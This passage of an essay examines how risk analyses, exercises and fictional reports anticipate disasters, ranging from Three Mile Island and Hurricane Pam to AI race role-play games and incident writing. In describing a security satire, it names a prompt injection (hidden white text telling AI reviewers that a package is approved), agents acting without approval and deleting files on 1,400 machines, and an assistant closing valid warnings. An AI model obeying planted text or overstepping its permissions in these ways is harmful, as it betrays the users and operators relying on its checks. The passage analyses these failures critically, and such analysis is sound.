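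Psychologists had reason to expect that the margins set by Rasmussen's team were too narrow. The team had used the same procedure as experiments that Slovic and colleagues cite, in which people set limits that they were 98% sure contained a true value. These people should have been wrong 2% of the time, but they were wrong 20% to 50% of the time.

The electricity industry disputed part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply based on earlier work by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argued that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. By early 1979 large American power reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years without a meltdown, but this was too little experience to settle the matter. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 20 times Rasmussen's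 figure, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time would have been about two in three.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent Congress a statement in which the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commission also said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall reactor accident risk reliable. From then on it would send out the summary only with the statement and the Lewis report.

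Under the instructions that Hendrie enclosed, NRC staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision. A comparison can be right even when the absolute estimates are wrong. In the cooling example, if every part failed twice as often as the analysts thought, a second valve would still be a better purchase than a third pump.

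### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

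The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed. But the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the flow. The top of the core boiled dry and about half of the fuel melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) attributed the accident to human, institutional and mechanical failures. Equipment failures had started it and helped confuse the operators, whose training had left them unprepared. Their mistakes had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

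WASH-1400 had covered much of this sequence, but not its most important step.

| What happened at Three Mile Island | In WASH-1400? |
|---|---|
| A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped | Yes |
| A small leak, rather than a broken main pipe, led to the damage | Yes; small leaks made up much of the calculated risk for reactors of this general type |
| Operators made mistakes | Partly, mainly as a chance of omitting or botching a required step |
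| Operators misunderstood the plant and cut back cooling that was working | Little allowance |
| The reactor was a Babcock & Wilcox design | No; the team analysed one plant by Westinghouse and one by General Electric |

The Kemeny Commission found that, on WASH-1400's own figures, people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island after more than 400 reactor-years of operation. That seems hard to reconcile with a meltdown rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which would give only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years. The figures probably made a leak of this kind unsurprising, but not the melted fuel that followed. The emergency pumps were meant to keep such a leak from melting the fuel, and they worked until the operators intervened.

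Design-basis accidents had encouraged regulators to focus on large accidents rather than small failures. A main pipe break unfolds so fast that the equipment has to respond automatically, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for people to intervene and make mistakes. The Kemeny Commission criticised the industry and its regulators for studying huge accidents thoroughly while neglecting combinations of minor failures, which are likely to happen much more often.

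A real near miss had already exposed the problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox design, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and the crew noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, and asked for clearer instructions to operators. According to the Kemeny Commission, he wrote the memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and no new instructions followed.

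Better calculations alone might not have conveyed the danger. The ACRS, a committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, had three of its fellows apply WASH-1400's failure rates and methods to Davis-Besse and to a 1978 event at the Rancho Seco plant in California. It found that how analysts treated human error could have a very large effect on the result. Analysts could not estimate from the single event at Davis-Besse how often operators would act as that crew had.

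### Branches missing from the tree

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of possible failures is incomplete. They gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students received a tree with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

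The average answers, which Slovic and colleagues later republished, were as follows, in percentages:

| Cause | Students, full tree (93) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 10.8 | removed |
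| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 24.8 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

The students with the pruned tree put 14% under "all other problems". If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 46.8%, which is the 7.8% from the full tree plus the shares of the three branches they could not see. They assigned most of the difference to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which they could see. A second group of 26 students, whose tree lacked those three branches instead, put 22.7% under "all other problems" when they should have put 61.1%.

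The mechanics should have assigned a probability of 44.1% to "all other problems" but assigned 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That may be a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But there were few mechanics, and they still left out more than half of the missing probability.

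In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make a system look safer and distort which of its parts seem dangerous. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged the same problems to be more important when their branch was divided into two.

A speculative incident report is like a tree with nearly every branch removed, although the experiment did not use stories. If its readers behave like the students, they will give too much weight to the one cause they have read about and too little to the rest. A sentence warning them about other causes would probably not help much, since the students had such a warning and still made this mistake.

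Missing branches matter most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose an analyst calculates a 1 in a million chance of disaster a year, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the tree omits another route to the same disaster, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The possible omission alone adds 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the calculated risk. In its instructions of January 1979, the NRC similarly cautioned that it is difficult to place high confidence in estimates well below the values set by experience.

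A count of real failures includes those with causes nobody thought of. About 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues, and an engineer can use that figure without listing the causes. Yet engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam. Those at the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976.

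## Rehearsed disasters: Hurricane Pam and role-played AI crises

In a scenario exercise, also called a tabletop exercise, people act out their response to an emergency, which the organisers may script in advance or let develop during play. The exercise is meant to show what a roomful of officials would do and whether they could carry out their own plan. Fault trees can't show this, although they include operators among the parts that can fail. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed the flooding of New Orleans, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

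### Hurricane Pam

The exercise grew out of a near miss in September 1998, when Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans, much of which lies below sea level behind levees, and veered away at the last moment. The next year planners met to work out what would have happened if it hadn't turned. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina, Louisiana asked in August 2000 for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan. Enough money for an exercise came through only in March 2004, and the state had to spend it by the end of September.

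That left no time to write a plan and then test it, so the planners decided to hold the exercise first and write the plan from whatever the participants came up with. FEMA hired a disaster consulting firm, IEM, whose president later described the work to the same committee. Beriwal (2006) explained in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that planning, training and testing normally take two and a half to four and a half years, but IEM had 53 days to prepare the first workshop.

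From 16 to 23 July, more than 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, where IEM gave them an invented storm, Hurricane Pam, and a long list of its consequences. Pam was a strong Category 3 hurricane, the middle of five grades, with sustained winds of 120 miles per hour, according to FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004). It moved slowly, which lets the sea pile up higher against the coast, and left New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. In the scenario, only 36% of the 1.9 million residents and tourists in southeast Louisiana had left beforehand, and 61,290 people died.

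The officials planned their response in groups, working on subjects such as search and rescue, shelter and temporary medical care. They added more subjects as the week went on, including how to pump the city dry. They found that nobody had a plan for teaching the children who would lose their schools. For rescues they devised "lily pads", places on the nearest high ground where boats and helicopters would leave people before going back for more, while other teams took those already dropped off to medical centres. By 6 August IEM had turned the groups' notes into a 120-page draft plan.

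### Pam compared with Katrina

Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. In her testimony, Beriwal compared IEM's predictions with what people knew about the real storm by January 2006.

| | Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | They broke |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
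| People without electricity in Louisiana | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Long-term displacement | 1.1 million in Louisiana | 1 million on the Gulf Coast, mostly from Louisiana |
| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons in Louisiana |
| Hospitals | 15% in the region affected | All in New Orleans affected |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80% to 90% |
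| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

IEM was judging its own work, and a few rows compare slightly different things, but most of the figures are close for a forecast made in under two months. The worst errors were that IEM predicted far too many deaths and far too little damage to hospitals.

IEM also got part of the cause wrong. In the Pam scenario, water flowed over levees that stayed intact, so the exercise would have taught an engineer little about how the levees might break. The mistake mattered much less to rescue crews, who faced flooded streets either way.

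Pam's projected death toll was the figure most likely to frighten people, and it was about 56 times too high by the January 2006 count. A speaker at an online forum for emergency managers, hosted by EIIP (2005), attributed the difference largely to the evacuation, which explains most of the gap but not all of it. In Pam, about 1.2 million people stayed behind and about 5% of them died. With Katrina's evacuation rate of 80% to 90% and the same death rate among those who stayed, the projected toll would have been between about 9,600 and 19,000. That is still roughly 9 to 17 times too high, or two to five times if everyone still missing had died. Katrina moved faster than Pam, which may account for some of the remaining gap, though the flooding was about as deep.

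Beriwal suggests that officials had the predicted deaths in mind when Katrina approached. New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation for the first time in its history. If she is right, the prediction proved wrong partly because officials acted on it, and exercises like Pam can save lives this way. But she also credits accurate weather forecasts and heavy news coverage, and nobody can know what would have happened without Pam.

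### The missing buses

The exercise did not cover evacuation before the storm. FEMA thought the original proposal was too expensive, so Louisiana cut that subject and five others in April 2004. Witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. FEMA had known since at least May 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own.

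Rescued people would also need transport. A follow-up workshop planned for September 2004 fell through because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, and the officials did not work on transport until July 2005. The head of the city's emergency office told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. They drew up a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, although a FEMA official had suggested they would need 5,000 buses a day. They reported that less than 10% of the planning for transporting people was done. When Katrina struck a month later, no level of government had arranged the buses.

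By then, copies of the draft plan had circulated widely within FEMA. On 27 August, FEMA staff predicted that Katrina would be worse than Pam. That night or the next, staff at the federal response centre searched the plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had yet addressed. CBS News reported that the plan also allowed for sending federal help before the state asked for it.

Rescuers did use the lily pads, and saved thousands of people. But they left many of them on dry ground for days without food or water, because the buses meant to take them onward were missing. Officials had also foreseen that floodwater would trap patients in hospitals and nursing homes, but had not worked out how to get them out.

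The Senate committee concluded that officials had predicted the catastrophe and failed to prepare for it. The charge is fair, but the exercise did give responders something to use where participants could finish the work on paper, as with the medical centres. Knowing about a problem changed very little when solving it required contracts, drivers and money. A rehearsal is better judged by how many gaps people close afterwards than by how accurate its script was.

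### A role-played race to advanced AI

The officials in Baton Rouge played themselves, in a disaster whose course IEM had already fixed. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, players take the parts of presidents and chief executives, and their decisions help determine the plot. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, described an early version after more than 30 events. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, analysed 43 later games, nearly 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. (The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a story of AI takeover, also used exercises to prepare it.)

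A game runs like this:

1. The players, usually 8 to 12 of them, form four teams: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent.
2. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, and then each one commits to its moves without knowing the others'. It may take two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and it divides its researchers and computing power among AI projects. It can keep its choices secret.
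3. The facilitator rules on all the moves at once, often with dice. A hack is more likely to succeed if the attacker has more "cyber power" than the defender. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may demand extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit.
4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world. AI products cause problems such as disinformation and unemployment, and if the teams neglect them, a score for global stability falls. It starts at 7 out of 10 and may be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
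5. Research climbs a "technology tree" with four levels. At the top is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice usually decides whether it is safe.

Across the games, teams repeatedly stole each other's AI secrets, and companies lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves until the last turns. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and in quite a few games the side losing the race attacked the side winning it. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. A few games produced a treaty to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, but at least one party usually cheated. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team the chance to delay deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept.

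### What the games are evidence of

Gruetzemacher and colleagues link most of these patterns to particular rules, so readers can ask how much of each outcome came from the players.

| Outcome | What the designers and facilitators supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead by design unless governments act early | Governments that mostly reacted late |
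| American policy lurches | An election every two turns, settled by dice | Their idea of how a new president would behave |
| The United States struggles to nationalise companies | Extra rolls | The decision to try |
| China's government and company act as one | Two separate teams, with no instruction to merge | The merger |
| Nobody delays deployment | An explicit offer to delay | The refusal |

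In the games, companies outpace governments, and Washington finds it hard to nationalise them. These results are mainly evidence of what the designers believed in about 2020. The designers may have been right, but 43 games under the same rules can't confirm those rules, because the rules shaped the results.

The merger of the Chinese teams mostly reflects how the players imagine China, since most of them were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The refusal to delay is the most interesting result, because the rules left the choice open and many players knew a lot about AI safety. Still, they had spent several hours trying to win, and they risked only a bad ending. A real chief executive would have more to lose from both a disaster and a delay.

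Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest, so the paper uses words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. A stronger test would change one rule at a time, for example by abolishing the elections, and use facilitators who had no part in the design.

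One element of the game, the pace of AI progress, did match later events. The designers set this pace without the players' input. They made it faster than they expected, partly to jolt the players, and by 2024 they found that it had been more accurate than their own forecasts.

### Role-play as a forecasting method

Avin and colleagues defend role-play partly by arguing that it can predict decisions better than experts can. The claim rests on experiments with real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave participants descriptions of six conflicts they were unlikely to recognise and asked what the parties had decided. Some participants read the description and gave their judgement. Others acted out the dispute in the roles of the people involved, and their group's decision counted as the forecast. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically,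 made forecasts using any method they liked. Role-play was right 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement.

Critics suggested that the conflicts might not have suited game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists preferred. In one, Syria had dammed the Euphrates in 1975 and begun to fill the reservoir, Iraq was losing water, and both countries had massed troops on the border. Nine out of ten groups of students who acted out the talks reached the same decision as the real negotiators.

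Over eight conflicts, all involving interaction between the parties, the results were:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | – | 28% |
| Students' unaided judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students' role-play | 105 | 62% |

Role-play beat the other methods in all eight conflicts, though only 29% of the role-plays were right about a protest by Dutch artists. The game theorists' years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, reports a similar gap in *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), where 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. The two sets of evidence overlap, since three of the conflicts in the 2002 study came from Armstrong's earlier work. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary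 on that study, he argues that any biases in the study favoured the game theorists.

Real precedents also help. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time.

People can fail to act on a good forecast, as they did in New Orleans. In 1999 the managers of a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, acted out how their new competitors would behave. The result contradicted their beliefs, so they ignored it. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost", although he said this with hindsight.

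These results support a fairly narrow use of role-play. Armstrong says in *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* that it predicts best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change. In the experiments, participants forecast a single decision by choosing from a short list. Intelligence Rising has four teams, unlimited options and a long series of decisions. If role-play got each decision right 62% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get four in a row right about 15% of the time.

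Technical accidents pose a more basic problem for role-play. Students can reproduce the talks between Iraq and Syria because people made the real decision, and people in similar positions tend to feel similar pressures. But acting can't show whether a levee will break or whether an AI agent will mistake an email for an instruction. In Pam, the flood had to come from a computer model and a team of scientists, and in Intelligence Rising, dice rolls determine whether the most advanced AI is safe. Role-play might predict whether a company would delay a release after a worrying test, but the players would need to get the test result from elsewhere.

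### A procedure tested on paper

The response to an AI accident would also involve parties with conflicting interests. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal procedure with three phases. Before releasing one of the most advanced AI systems, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at most, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. Afterwards the agency would investigate, with extensive access to the system, and could order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

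Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. If staff discover that an amateur has done so with the model's help, the definition would require them to report it even if the attack failed. It would cover near misses that many reporting rules leave out. It would also give companies a reason to write vague claims, which are harder to weaken.

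Ortega ends by applying the procedure to a hypothetical spear-phishing attack, in which criminals send deceptive emails tailored to their victims. Working through a case like this can show whether the phases fit together and whether the agency would have the powers it needs. But one author decides what the company, the agency and the attackers do, so nobody challenges those choices. A company's lawyers might spend the first 24 hours arguing that the claim still stood. People from a real company and a real agency could act out that dispute, since role-play has worked well for this kind of question. The exercise might also reveal a gap like the missing bus drivers, such as an agency with no engineer on call at the weekend.

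## Fiction written as an official report

Readers can see that one author decided everything in Ortega's hypothetical attack, but they may forget that the same is true of a novel written as the findings of an official inquiry, because they associate that form with evidence. In August 2018, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute in California, published such a novel, *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean Nuclear Attacks Against the United States*. It is presented as the work of an American government commission writing in 2023 about a war three years earlier that killed 1.4 million Americans.

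### A war that nobody wants

In the story, talks between the United States and North Korea have broken down by March 2020. American bombers fly towards the North Korean border and turn away at the last minute, and American and South Korean forces are holding a large exercise. Then a South Korean airliner strays into North Korean airspace.

Jervis (2018), a political scientist who had written a great deal about how leaders misread each other, reviewed the novel in *A Horrifying and Believable Path to Nuclear War With North Korea*. The table follows his account of the crisis, which lasts about 36 hours.

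| Decision | Why it seemed sensible | What the people deciding overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean air defence crews shoot down the aircraft | American bombers had been testing the border | It was an airliner full of schoolchildren |
| South Korea's president fires six missiles at an air defence headquarters and a palace of Kim Jong Un, without telling Washington | A small strike would punish Kim, and the threat of a larger one would restrain him | Kim would assume that Washington had ordered it |
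| Kim fires nuclear missiles at South Korea and Japan, but none at the United States | He would disrupt an invasion, and his restraint would give President Trump a reason to stop | No invasion was coming |
| The United States bombs North Korea's missiles and tries to kill Kim | Nobody could bargain with a man who had just destroyed Seoul and Tokyo | Kim had held back his long-range missiles in the hope of ending the war |
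| Kim launches the long-range missiles | The Americans were trying to kill him | Attacking a country's leaders makes a war harder to stop |

Bad luck contributes to the mistakes. After the South Korean strike, Kim's phone stops working because the network is overloaded, and his aides assume the cause is an American cyberattack. Then they see a tweet in which Trump promises that "Little Rocket Man" won't be a bother for much longer.

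Unlike an ordinary thriller, Lewis's book reveals its ending in the title, so readers stop wondering what will happen and pay attention to why. In an interview, *Tell Us 5 Things About Your Book* (Williams, 2018), Lewis described the drama as people with limited information making a decision "that seems smart to them, but that the reader knows is terrible".

Lewis had tried to make the same case in non-fiction, but people resisted it. They reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war because it would be crazy. "It's very hard to reason someone into an unreasonable outcome," he said in a WNYC radio interview, *How Nuclear War With North Korea Could Happen*. It was easier to show them a series of bad decisions. He also wanted the story to have no villains, so that readers could almost talk themselves into making the same choices.

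### Real events in an invented chain

Lewis built much of the story from real events. According to the Washington Examiner's *After the Bombs Fell* (2018), everything in the story that predates its publication really happened. The lost airliner resembles one that Soviet forces shot down in 1983. Kim's dead phone is based on Lewis's research into North Korea's mobile network, whose former manager said that senior leaders had no secure channel outside it. Lewis told Keating in a Slate interview that he took all the survivors' accounts from Hiroshima because it didn't feel right to make up suffering when real testimony existed.

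Some critics found Trump's tweets unrealistic. Lewis replied in *How the coronavirus outbreak is like a nuclear attack* (Lewis and Krzyzaniak, 2020) that most were real tweets about American politics with the names changed. Facini (2018), in *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean Nuclear Attacks*, admired the "deeply researched footnotes" but thought Trump's behaviour tended towards parody and would put off some readers.

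A footnote can show that an event similar to one step in the story has happened before, but not that the next step would follow. For example, the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 did not start a war.

Jervis tested the steps against what he knew of the governments involved. He found the South Korean strike perhaps the least plausible, because Seoul had never responded forcefully to a North Korean provocation and had always consulted Washington. He thought 36 hours was unlikely but possible, and noted that the story included almost no diplomacy. He thought a more calculated path was at least as likely, in which talks fail, missile tests resume, and Washington tries a limited "bloody nose" strike that escalates. Even so, he considered the story among the most convincing accounts he had read of how events can spiral out of control.

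Leonard, a former military strategist, gave the novel a one-word review: "Plausible." Lewis himself put the chance of his scenario at about 1%, in The Verge's *This is how a leading arms expert imagines a North Korean nuclear attack*. Both could be right. Suppose the story has seven steps: the talks fail, an airliner strays, North Korea shoots it down, South Korea retaliates, Kim attacks his neighbours, the Americans bomb him, and he attacks them. If each step had a 52% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be:

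0.52⁷ ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A reader could think every step more likely than not and still be right to bet heavily against the war.

There was no nuclear attack in March 2020, but anyone who accepted the 1% estimate would have expected that, so the outcome hardly tests the estimate. The real emergency that month was Covid-19. Lewis argued that the novel had captured the same failure, in which advisers were so busy managing the president that they neglected the crisis. But this comparison leaves out almost everything specific in the story, including the war, and such a loose prediction is easy to confirm.

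### What the commission's voice hides

Readers disagreed about whether the characters could have avoided the war. Leonard saw "a geopolitical perfect storm from which there is no hope of escape", but The Verge's interviewer was surprised by how many chances the characters had to choose differently. Reports on real disasters can leave both impressions. RealClearBooks' *Imagining Nuclear War With North Korea* (2018) compares the novel with the inquiries into Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also found that those disasters could have been avoided.

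Those commissions worked back from attacks that had happened. Lewis started with the *Washington Post*'s question of how a war might begin, then picked the mistakes that would lead to one. He told WNYC that he only had to "curate" existing behaviour and add a little bad luck. Had he picked different mistakes, the crisis would have ended without a war. Jervis points out that even desperate-looking crises usually end without a major war, but governments seldom appoint commissions to explain why war was avoided.

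A critic quoted by the Middlebury Institute called the novel "an attempt to give us hindsight before it's too late". It may also give readers hindsight bias, since they know the ending before they judge the decisions.

Knowing the causes of the fictional war doesn't settle what to do about North Korea either. Jervis infers that Lewis wanted more conciliatory policies, but thinks some readers might instead favour striking first.

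### An invented outage for teaching engineers

Google's engineers invented a much smaller disaster to show colleagues how to write a postmortem. Their *Example Postmortem* appears in the company's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It describes how a search engine for Shakespeare's works failed for 66 minutes on 21 October 2015. Few readers could mistake it for a real postmortem, because it mentions a lost sonnet found in the glove compartment of a DeLorean, and its engineers include "docbrown" and "martym", named after characters in the film *Back to the Future*.

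The engineering is more serious. The timeline runs like this:

- **14:51** News of the sonnet breaks. Two minutes later traffic has risen 88-fold, and by 14:57 every search is failing.
- **15:01** docbrown declares an incident and puts a colleague, jennifer, in charge.
- **15:10** martym adds the sonnet to the collection and starts to rebuild the search index.
- **15:18** Another engineer finds the fault in the server logs and confirms it in the code.
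- **15:23** docbrown sends all traffic to one "sacrificial" group of servers, so that the team can add capacity elsewhere without the new servers crashing at once.
- **15:32** jennifer moves some traffic back too early, and the other servers start failing again. The team finds that its whiteboard calculation was wrong by a factor of about ten.
- **15:36** She reverses the change, and the new index reaches every server group.
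- **16:00** The service is back to normal.

People searched for a word in the sonnet that Shakespeare had used nowhere else. Each search for a missing word leaked a file descriptor, a handle that a program needs for every file or connection it opens, and a server that ran out of them crashed. The leak normally caused too few failures for anyone to notice. Google gives the root cause as the leak combined with exceptionally high load, and the trigger as the sudden rise in traffic. Engineers can repair the leak even though they can't prevent such surges.

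The account of the whiteboard error doesn't name anyone. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of the book, tells engineers to ask why a person had incomplete or incorrect information instead of assigning blame, because "you can't 'fix' people" but you can fix systems.

The lessons come under three headings. The first covers what went well, which included the monitoring. The second includes the team's lack of practice with cascading failures, in which one breakdown leads to others. Under the third, "where we got lucky", the engineers note that a mailing list had the text of the sonnet, that the logs pointed to the leak, and that adding the sonnet to the index stopped the searches that were crashing the servers. Google explains in a footnote that this heading is really for near misses. It prompts engineers to ask how long the outage would have lasted if an email about the sonnet had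 not been at the top of martym's inbox.

The book also includes the team's live record of the same outage, O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document*. At 15:28 it still lists adding the sonnet as a task to do, 18 minutes after martym added it. In a real outage, an investigator could check the logs to see whether the record was out of date or the task was unfinished because the new index had not yet reached every server group, but this outage is fictional and has no logs.

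Engineers can also act out an outage. Google calls its version the Wheel of Misfortune, and its *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* lists the exercise among the company's responses to new kinds of failure. One engineer, the leader, plays the failing system, and another, the trainee, plays the person on call. If they act out the Shakespeare outage, the leader might announce that every search is failing. When the trainee asks for the crash rate, the leader replies that it is very high and the same everywhere. The trainee must then decide whether to read the logs, add servers or call for help.

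The reader of a postmortem gets the relevant clues in order, whereas the trainee has to find them among all the others. The leader already knows how the system fails and can take the answer from a real postmortem. Google later switched to a real case for teaching people to write postmortems, using one of its own outages in a workbook chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*.

### A satire of automated security

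*Incident Report: CVE-2026-LGTM* (Nesbitt, 2026), published in June, is a parody of a company's report on a security breach. A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw, and programmers write LGTM, for "looks good to me", when they approve each other's code. In the story, a malicious software package that steals passwords and other credentials gets past seven AI security checks. The attack ends after almost four days, when the attacker's AI agent reads a file congratulating it on completing its mission, treats the message as true, and deletes itself.

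The plot is absurd, but Nesbitt aims at things that companies do or could easily do:

| Practice | What happens in the satire |
|---|---|
| AI tools read text written by strangers | Near-white text on a white background tells automated reviewers that the package is approved, and the first one believes it |
| Companies buy several AI checks and treat them as independent | Every agent involved, including the attacker's, runs on the same underlying model |
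| AI assistants handle bug reports | One closes a correct warning within eight seconds, then closes a human's warning as a duplicate of a request for dark mode |
| Bots update software automatically | A bot tells about 9,000 projects to install a repaired version that doesn't exist, so another agent creates it by renumbering the malicious one |
| Agents make repairs without approval | One deletes files on 1,400 machines, misses the malware and causes the entire outage that customers notice |
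| Companies put off recommended repairs | Digital signatures for software, first planned in 2022, are still on the list |

The hidden text works like the email in the EchoLeak flaw. The shared model is a source of common-cause failure, as the cables were at Browns Ferry, so seven checks may catch little more than one would. A security team can ask its suppliers today which models they use. The answer will be useful even if agents never sign a treaty dividing up the company's computers, as they do on Nesbitt's third day.

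Nesbitt gives the root cause as seven AI models in a row: "Six assumed another had read the code; the seventh read it and apologised." The joke is good but doesn't match the timeline. The first check accepted a forged approval, and three others ran out of capacity while reading the script of *Bee Movie*, which the attacker had put in front of the malware. Nesbitt may have intended the mismatch, but readers can easily miss it because a neat sentence under the heading "Root Cause" seems conclusive.

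A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, was struck by how many others there had not realised the report was satire. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the format can make even a very silly story believable.

### Real incidents, reports without an inquiry

Companies can also produce a convincing report on a real incident without investigating it properly. Hochstein, a software engineer who manages incidents, warned in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (June 2026) about reports written entirely by large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. He doesn't mind using LLMs to gather material, but he objects to letting them write the explanation, because people often discover that they don't understand something only when they try to explain it in writing.

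An LLM might invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and the report would still sound right to anyone who didn't know the details. Hochstein thinks using LLMs to write reports is more dangerous than using them to write code or diagnose outages. Engineers test code, and an outage continues if the diagnosis is wrong, but there is no obvious way to test a report. He also doubts that people who use an LLM to avoid writing a report will put much effort into checking it.

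*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* offers some evidence of how common such errors are. In the study, LLM summaries of security incidents left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Between 42% and 77% of the summaries therefore had at least one of these faults, depending on the overlap. Newer models may do better, but a full report is harder to write than a summary.

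Analysts who worked with the models needed less effort, and the summaries became more readable and consistent. This suggests that LLMs can safely help with some of the writing too if someone who knows the incident stays involved, although more readable summaries aren't necessarily more accurate.

Hochstein's other objection is that LLMs won't interview the people involved. Given the hospital's ordering log, an LLM could write something like the saline report in seconds, and might even spot the cancelled glove order in February. But the clerk who restored that order told nobody, and someone would have to ask why.

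## Twelve invented AI accidents from 2021

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes twelve invented accidents. In one, a witness explains the accident, unlike in the saline story, where nobody asked the clerk for an explanation. Arnold and Toner wrote for American policymakers and wanted them to collect reports of AI accidents, pay for safety research, develop standards and tests, and cooperate with other countries. They call their scenarios fictional but plausible, and most are only a paragraph or two long.

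### Robustness, specification and assurance

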